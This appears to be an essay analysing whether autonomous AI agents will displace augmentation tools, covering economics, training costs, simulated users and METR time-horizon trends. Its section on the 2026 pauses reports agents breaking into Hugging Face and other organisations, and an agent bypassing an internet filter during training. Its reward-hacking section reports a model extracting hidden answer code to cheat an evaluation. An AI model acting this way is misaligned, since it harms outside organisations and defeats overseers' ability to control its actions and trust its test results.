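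Sales can grow even while market share shrinks. If the tool users' sales grow by 10% a year and the agent users' by 32%, the ratio of agent users' sales to tool users' sales still rises by a fifth a year. After 12 years the tool users' share has fallen from 90% of the market to half, but their sales have more than tripled. A small company could do very well in a market like that.

The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same and that any customer will switch. Agents would take over faster if tool users copied their rivals instead of slowly losing share to them. But if a tenth of customers always insist on a person in charge, the tool users' share stops falling at a tenth.

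### Spending, revenue and use in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about $2 billion a day, as much as Thinking Machines raised in less than a year. Not all of this capital spending is for AI, but no small actor can influence AI's direction by outspending companies of this size.

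The leading laboratories' revenue has also grown quickly. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, above $65 billion at the end of July. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) gives a similar figure of almost $70 billion for OpenAI. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so the numbers are uncertain.

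Investment in data centres does not automatically favour agents over tools, because a data centre can run either just as easily. A sceptic can reply that the owners need customers who will use all that capacity. A person can read only so many answers in a day, whereas any number of agents can work through the night. The owners therefore have a reason to promote agents even where tools would serve the customer equally well.

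McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The ratio of companies expanding their use to those not doing so therefore rose by about 80%, which would put it near the bottom of the table above. But the companies expanding their use of agents may well be using augmentation tools too, and the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Many firms are probably adopting agents before they can see an advantage in their accounts, because they expect one or fear that rivals will get one.

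### Can support change the direction?

Profit also affects what researchers work on. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with a clean and a dirty way of producing much the same thing. In the model, researchers work on whichever method would earn them more from a discovery. Those earnings depend on prices, the size of the market and how advanced each method already is, because new discoveries build on old ones. If buyers readily switch between the two products, the more advanced method attracts the research, which puts it further ahead.

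If the dirty method starts ahead, the market alone will keep it there. But a government can subsidise clean research and tax pollution until the clean method has caught up. After that, researchers will keep working on the clean method because it is profitable, and the subsidy can end. So even in a model where incentives determine the direction of research, temporary support can change that direction permanently.

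We can apply a simplified form of the same reasoning to tools and agents. Suppose agents are twice as good as tools, and whichever gets the research improves by 15% a year. If support moves all the research to tools, they catch up in about five years. If the support begins three years later, agents are by then three times as good, and the support has to last eight years. Each year of waiting adds a year to the support needed.

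This works only if tools and agents are close substitutes. If they are weak substitutes, the model implies that temporary support can redirect research but the dirty industry keeps growing. The support must also be large enough to move most researchers. A government might manage that, but a charity offering a few dozen stipends could not. A small actor has a better chance in a branch of research so new that hardly anyone works on it.

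Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that the incentives to automate are distorted. The United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, which encourages firms to replace workers even where helping them would create more value. He thinks most of the gains from technology come from letting people do new things. In his example, if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had pottery and tunics without effort, but not the many things that people have learned to make since.

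Workers who become replaceable lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change the incentives. His argument therefore requires governments to act while workers still have that influence. It also requires people to remain useful in inventing and doing new things. Barnett and colleagues would deny that this holds in the long run. Unlike the Greek robots in the example, which could only do the work that existed when somebody built them, an AI that could do any job could also do the inventing.

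Drago bases his hope on what happened to solar power after governments and investors paid for the years when it could not compete. Solar power has a learning curve, meaning that manufacturers find ways to cut costs as they produce more. People often estimate that the cost of solar panels falls by about a fifth each time total production doubles. At that rate, cutting the cost to a third takes about five doublings, or roughly thirty times the original total. Somebody has to buy the expensive early panels, and Drago notes that the American space programme provided an early market.

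He expects augmentation tools to follow a similar curve, with workers who fear for their jobs as the early buyers. He also thinks consumer companies learn faster than companies that sell to large firms. Facebook, for example, has to change faster than Asana, which sells project management software. This depends on those buyers still having money, so the support has to come early. His own company would profit from such a market, as Mechanize would from full automation.

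Tools and agents often run on the same general models, so customers who pay for tools may also be paying for better agents, whereas buying solar panels did not make coal plants cheaper. Only some of what a tool company learns helps tools in particular, such as how to explain an answer or when to interrupt the user. For Drago's comparison with solar panels and coal to hold, the learning curve would have to be steep in those skills.

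Dafoe is cautious about cases like solar power. He thinks people often exaggerate how much early choices matter, because the technology that won was usually more viable anyway. To steer, somebody has to identify two workable paths, find one that others are not already pursuing, and predict where each will lead. Anyone who could reliably identify workable paths could build a great business. He still considers the idea of steering very important, and gives the seat belt as an example, since people could in principle have invented it before the car.

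### The pauses of 2026

The frontier laboratories' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how tightly competition constrains them. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this behavior from a company whose rivals have not accepted the same restraint.

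A series of incidents with agents followed. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, by Axios (August 2026).

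Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It later said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

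On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round a filter on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training in which its most capable models use tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

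These decisions show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks without collapsing. OpenAI's reported revenue rose between August and late September. But a short pause does little harm even under strong competition. If a rival grows 100% a year faster, the ratio between the two companies changes by less than 3% in two weeks, so we cannot infer from the pauses how strong competition is. The companies also had commercial reasons to stop, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's systems.

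So far the companies have postponed work on agents but not abandoned it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It kept its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Its rivals did not stop either. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

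Some company leaders now want AI companies to exercise restraint together, so that each loses less ground to competitors by doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

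A company would provide better evidence of slack if it kept people in charge after its agents became reliable, and still kept its customers for several years while its rivals put agents in charge.

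## Why autonomous agents are cheaper to train than tools for people

A company that wants to keep people in charge still has to train a model to work well with them. Premise 3 of the sceptical case is that this costs more than training an autonomous agent, because people have to supply the scores used in training.

### How a program's score trains a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each task many times, and its attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. When the task is to repair a program, an attempt scores 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

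In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Engineers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

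*Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the quantity that this training maximises, which we can write as:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p₀)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a task, and y for the model's whole response to it. r(x, y) is the reward for that response, and E means the average over tasks and the model's responses to them. The model in training, p_θ, assigns a probability to every possible response, and p₀ is the reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p_θ has moved from p₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

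The formula does not require a program to do the scoring. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses nearly the same formula for rewards from human ratings. But training needs a great many scores, so their price matters.

### The market for training environments

Training an agent also requires an environment, which consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. One example is a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings. The model might be asked to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a program then checks its answer.

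Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI laboratories about the trade in training environments for a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Specialised startups build many of the environments, as do companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Laboratories build some themselves. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, they buy the rest partly because copying existing websites is slow, routine engineering.

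A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Mechanize, the company for which Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay, estimates that a laboratory then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task.

Figures for total spending are less certain. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's actual spending in the tens of millions a year and expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave Anthropic well short of $1 billion. Computing costs far more. OpenAI's computing for research and development is projected to cost $19 billion in 2026.

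The interviews also give a reason to doubt that laboratories choose what to train by which signal is cheapest. Maths problems are among the easiest tasks to make, since a program only has to check the answer. Yet one interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking, and another said that training on them carries over poorly to other abilities. Demand is growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, even though these often require copies of business software. Laboratories seem willing to pay more for a signal if they expect customers to pay for the resulting skill.

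### What a person's judgement costs

Suppose a company builds an environment for $10,000 and uses it to score a million attempts by an agent. Each score costs one cent, excluding computing costs. Suppose also that scoring an augmentation tool takes a half-hour session with a person paid $40 an hour. Each score then costs $20, or 2,000 times as much. A million sessions would cost $20 million and occupy 250 people full-time for a year. A frontier laboratory could afford that, but most small actors could not.

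These invented wages are not far from real ones. For a study of writing assistants in *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 per conversation, and the conversations averaged 28.4 minutes.

Computing costs narrow the relative gap, because the model has to produce a response whoever scores it. If each attempt takes a dollar of computing, an attempt with a one-cent score costs $1.01 and one with a $20 score costs $21, a ratio of about 21. The price of the score matters less as tasks get longer.

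Waiting is harder to avoid because each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced, so it can't begin until the previous round's scores arrive. If a laboratory had to wait two weeks to see how people's decisions turned out, 300 rounds would take more than eleven years.

People's judgements are also noisy. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), people chose between replies from two writing assistants. After at least 450 choices, the 95% confidence interval for one assistant's win rate still ran from 46.5% to 54.9%. It is harder to measure whether someone learned something or decided well than which reply they prefer. Researchers would have to test the person later and compare the result with those of people who had not used the tool.

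### Training with simulated users

Much of this cost disappears if another model plays the user. Wu and colleagues built their assistant, CollabLLM, this way. They argue that the usual training rewards a model for its next reply, which favours answering immediately even when asking the user a question first would save work later. So they scored each reply by how the conversation went afterwards.

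To score each reply, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user for up to two more turns, and they repeated this three times. They scored the result of each conversation, for instance by testing the code or comparing the document with a target article, then subtracted a penalty for length and added another model's rating of how well the assistant had engaged the user. The reply's reward was the average of the three totals.

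Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on these rewards. With simulated users, it did on average 18.5% better at the tasks, and 46.3% better on interactivity, than the best untrained version. The task gains look smaller in absolute terms. The coding pass rate, for example, rose from 11% to 13%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with an assistant. With CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% with the untrained model, and CollabLLM users spent 10.4% less time. The 17.6-point difference matches the 17.6% rise in satisfaction that the paper reports. This is evidence that training with simulated users can produce a tool people prefer, but we can't tell from satisfaction and speed whether anyone became a better writer.

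In a later, less encouraging experiment, Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant and changed only the simulated user. When an ordinary model role-played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The figure rose to 58.1% when the researchers first trained the simulator on messages from real users. Making the simulator larger helped only when it had been trained on real messages.

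Suh and colleagues' result does not refute CollabLLM's, because they used a different assistant and reward, but it suggests that building good simulated users requires records of conversations with real ones. Companies with popular chatbots have plenty of these records, while a small actor has to rely on public collections such as WildChat, which Suh and colleagues used.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

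*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The best simulator scored 76.0 on the paper's 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The same agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, but in only 63.6% with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. An assistant trained on such customers may learn little about handling people who are impatient or leave out many of the facts.

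Training a simulator on real people's messages did not solve this. UserLM-8B, which was trained in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored only 62.0. Zhou and colleagues think small specialised models like this one had difficulty following a complicated role. A simulator may therefore be good enough to train a writing assistant but still play an airline customer poorly.

Simulators also imitate some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English, so assistants trained on them might serve those speakers less well.

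### A checkable score for good questions

A small university team has found a way to rely less on the simulated user's manner. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) began with detailed descriptions of photographs. They hid up to 15 details of each and had a model turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image. The assistant could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. Another model checked the assistant's final description for each hidden detail, and the assistant's reward was the share it had included.

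Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask rather than to guess. The team then tested it with 76 people over 456 rounds, in which they tried to reproduce a photograph. With the trained assistant, their images came closer to the target. They answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although the conversations used more words.

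The simulated user here was an ordinary role-playing model, the kind that failed in Suh and colleagues' experiment. It may have been enough because a question such as whether the car is red has a factual answer, whatever the user's temperament, and because the participants had the target picture in front of them. Someone deciding whether to change jobs has no such picture, and what she wants may change as she thinks about it. M R and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method makes it easy to score how well an assistant finds out what a person already wants, but not how well it helps her work out what to want.

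### Could a small group supply the signal?

The team's training set had only 290 tasks. At the prices Barber and Denain report, a set of that size would sell for $58,000 to $580,000. Training took up to 76,800 conversations (300 rounds of 256). At CollabLLM's rate of $10 per conversation, holding them with people would have cost up to $768,000. Simulation makes such training affordable for many small actors.

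Laboratories might also want the result, since interviewees described growing interest in environments where the model talks with a user over several turns. They said writing good tasks takes subject knowledge more than machine learning skill, so experienced mediators or teachers could have an advantage over engineers. A nonprofit could also offer its environment to every laboratory, whereas a commercial seller can earn four to five times as much by selling to only one.

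But laboratories have been building more environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret. They also prefer skills whose value they can measure, which brings back the original problem. And builders often can't tell how a laboratory uses the environments they sell, so a funder might never learn whether its grant changed a model.

A laboratory could also use the environment to train autonomous agents. A model that finds out what its user wants in three questions is a better augmentation tool, but it is also a better autonomous agent, since the user can leave it alone sooner. To favour tools, the reward would have to measure something about the person, such as how well a student does afterwards without the model. Simulated users are probably least reliable for this, because a model playing a student may not learn as a student does.

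### When models exploit the scorer

The one-cent score in the illustration leaves out the cost of making sure that the score measures what it should. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program may look up a later version of the code that already contains the repair. Barber and Denain's interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, and one said it takes many rounds of checking to achieve.

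In June 2026, METR (2026) used over 100 coding tasks to try to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats cheating attempts.

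| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The experiment was a test, not part of training, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. But if a scorer missed the cheating during training, it would reward it like an honest solution, and the next update would make the model more likely to cheat. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

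Automatic scoring can also be wrong when nobody cheats. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, a program scored each conversation by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Other researchers have since found faults in some of the tasks, so the exact percentages may be off.

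These problems make agents more expensive to train, but simulated users have the same weakness. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, an assistant trained with a simulated user raised its score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people saw no improvement. An engineer who finds a hole in a software test can often write a better test, whereas Suh and colleagues had to recruit 283 people to find out that the simulated user was too easy to satisfy.

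## The bitter lesson and the fate of hand-built tools

A small team that trains a good assistant can still lose its users to the next general model. Premise 4 of the sceptical case is that this will usually happen. People who defend the premise often cite a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. But Sutton wrote about research methods, and extending his argument to products requires several assumptions that he did not defend.

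### What Sutton claimed

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation work best in the end, by a wide margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge the only way to improve a program. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and the programs that can use it outperform the others.

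Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. A search program looks through many possible moves or answers. In 1997 a program that searched very deeply beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs beat Go champions by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern neural networks learn what to look for.

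Sutton sees a recurring pattern in AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which always helps at first and is satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Then a breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice because they compete for researchers' time.

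The methods that won in Sutton's history still used some human knowledge. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, recognised about 8,000 board patterns, and its designers had given each one a value. Vision networks still have convolution built in, applying the same small filter across the whole image. Sutton's history therefore supports reducing built-in knowledge but not eliminating it.

Success is easy to recognise in all of Sutton's cases, as it is in Gwern's chess example, but harder to recognise with many augmentation tools. The economist Brad DeLong, who reprinted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), agrees that scale has kept winning but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for that to continue.

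### From research methods to products

Some products could lose to a general model in just the way Sutton describes. Suppose a company writes 400 rules for spotting weak clauses in contracts. A model that has learned from enough contracts may pick up the same rules and others that nobody wrote down. To conclude that general models will absorb augmentation tools as a class, though, a sceptic has to assume quite a lot more:

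- The tool is useful because of the knowledge of the task built into it, and not because of, say, its access to a client's files.
- General models keep improving at the task, even if no program can check the result.
- They improve soon enough to matter to the product. Speech recognition took decades to change over.
- The tool's makers cannot simply adopt the better model themselves.
- Customers prefer the general model once they have considered its price and the trouble of switching.

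### Tools that general models caught up with

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on text that was about half financial. In the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, which had no special preparation for finance. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places. GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, so the comparison can't show what Bloomberg's data would have added to a model of equal size, but a customer choosing between the two products would not have cared why one was better.

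A more recent case concerns a scaffold, a program around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it should try again. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, sets puzzles that most people can solve but that are hard for AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's contest, names the refinement loop as the defining theme. In this loop, a system repeatedly proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it.

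Poetiq, a small startup, built a loop of this kind around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In December 2025 ARC Prize confirmed that the loop had raised the model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%, at about $31 a puzzle. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the same month, and its Pro version scored 54% without Poetiq's loop, at about half the cost. Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 inside the loop and reported about 75% on the public puzzles. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77% on the hidden puzzles by itself. General models caught up with Poetiq twice in three months, though Poetiq regained the lead in between by switching models.

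Laboratories also enter specialist markets on purpose. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI now offers Astra for Law, a version of its main model configured for lawyers. By OpenAI's own figures, it beat the ordinary version on a legal benchmark named after Harvey, a startup that sells AI to law firms. Specialisation still helped, but a frontier laboratory sold it. OpenAI also trained the ordinary model to follow the templates professionals use for slides and spreadsheets, a feature a small company might otherwise have offered.

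### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize compares models by running them all in the same plain scaffold, the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in this scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, as it already did in its own products, the score rose to 38.3%.

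GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, for about $19,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites the higher score. Several reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made this mistake too. It also reports that Astra with its reasoning switched off scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at full effort.

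A sceptic can point out that Astra scored 62.7% in the plain scaffold, beating its predecessor's 38.3% in the better one, about five weeks after OpenAI explained the improvement. The scores come from different sets of games, but the gap is large. However, the better scaffold added 25 points to the old model's score and 37 to the new one's, so it did not become redundant as the models improved.

Small actors should worry more that OpenAI supplied the feature that carries its system's reasoning forward. ARC Prize notes that this reasoning is hidden from outsiders. A small company can switch the feature on, but it can't build a rival version that reads the same reasoning. In another experiment, Astra could run its own code, and for a single game it wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols, all helpers of the kind people used to write by hand.

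### How long a lead lasts

METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how long a hand-built advantage survives. For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

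The first four figures in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a mistake, lowering recent values by up to a fifth.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
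| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on new tasks |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time for recent models are closer to four months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a figure of 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, as well as the estimate for Astra.

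Suppose a small team builds a scaffold that lets today's model handle tasks four times as long. If the length of task that new models can handle without a scaffold doubles every four months, they will catch up after two doublings, or eight months. In general, a scaffold that multiplies task length by k keeps its lead for D × log₂ k months, where D is the doubling time in months.

| Scaffold's advantage | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
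|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 16 times | 16 months | 28 months | 48 months |

A scaffold with a fourfold advantage keeps its lead for eight months, and it would need a sixteenfold advantage to keep it for twice as long. If the team spends six months building the scaffold and its fourfold advantage is over the model available at the start, only two of the eight months remain when it is finished. Those months could still be valuable if people badly need the tool then.

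All of this assumes the team never changes the model inside its scaffold. If it adopts each new model and the scaffold still multiplies task length by four, the team stays eight months ahead as long as that holds. If the scaffold helps newer models less, and its advantage shrinks steadily from fourfold to nothing over two years, the team is ahead for two years. Poetiq's experience looks more like this than like the simple calculation, though its lead was much shorter.

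### How far to trust the trend

The latest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is over 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates: GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original set and 214 minutes on the larger set that replaced it. METR found that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how the model's cheating was counted.

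The lifetime of a tool depends on the doubling time, which is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so an estimate of eight months would stay between seven and nine. A possible problem remains, because the reanalysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

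It is less clear that the trend applies to the work augmentation tools are for. METR's earlier tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had results a program could check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with new tasks, some of which call for judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are still improving on tasks that call for judgement. According to Faisal, all of them fell clearly below METR's bar for designing tests a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 came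 out borderline above it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own staff's research tasks. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. At that pace, a fourfold advantage in task length would last less than 14 months. But success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

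A hand-built tool may stay useful for longer when its user needs it to be right most of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. He also finds that this task length has grown far more slowly for OpenAI's agents than METR's trend would predict.

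Full professional assignments also remain hard. SemiAnalysis tested 20 models on long tasks in 11 fields, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, according to the Turkish site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Every model scored zero in law. Fourteen startups that sell training data wrote the tasks and have a commercial interest in showing what models still can't do. The results also don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched two weeks after SemiAnalysis published them.

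Progress may also be speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study that concluded AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this. Naam dates the faster pace from October 2025, so the recent doubling times already include much of it, and halving the lifetimes in the table to account for it would be a mistake.

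### What more computation does not supply

A better model does not by itself give users everything they need. A town council's deliberation tool, for example, may hold ten years of minutes in a layout the members know. The members may trust it because nobody with a stake in the decisions runs it, and the council's lawyers may have approved it for official use. The next general model will probably summarise a debate better, but it doesn't come with the minutes or the approval.

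Thinking Machines bases its objection to premise 4 on this kind of local knowledge, which METR's measurements largely leave out. The people METR timed knew no more about a task than a new employee would, and METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an experienced professional does in a day.

But these advantages don't always belong to the toolmaker. The council owns its minutes and can upload them to a frontier laboratory's product in an afternoon. Laboratories can copy a good layout, and they can afford the lawyers and audits that official approval requires. A small actor's position is safer if people value its independence.

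ARC Prize has this advantage because a company can't provide an independent test of its own models. Four frontier laboratories reported their ARC-AGI results in 2025. After a low score, OpenAI investigated the cause and published its findings, and ARC Prize now reports scores from both kinds of scaffold. So a small nonprofit influenced what some of the field's richest companies measured and explained in public. Its influence favoured autonomous agents, though, because the games test how well a model plays alone. A group that wanted to help augmentation tools would need an equally respected test of how much a model improves people's performance.

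Tests become obsolete too. No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. Six months later, Astra had a nearly perfect score with OpenAI's context management, and ARC Prize is already considering what its next test should measure.

Other tools improve when models do. A program that traces claims to their sources can use each new model to read the sources more accurately, while its archive and its links to libraries stay useful. Its makers gain whether they rent the model or download it, from progress that would ruin a company selling 400 hand-written rules.

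### Specialised systems that learn

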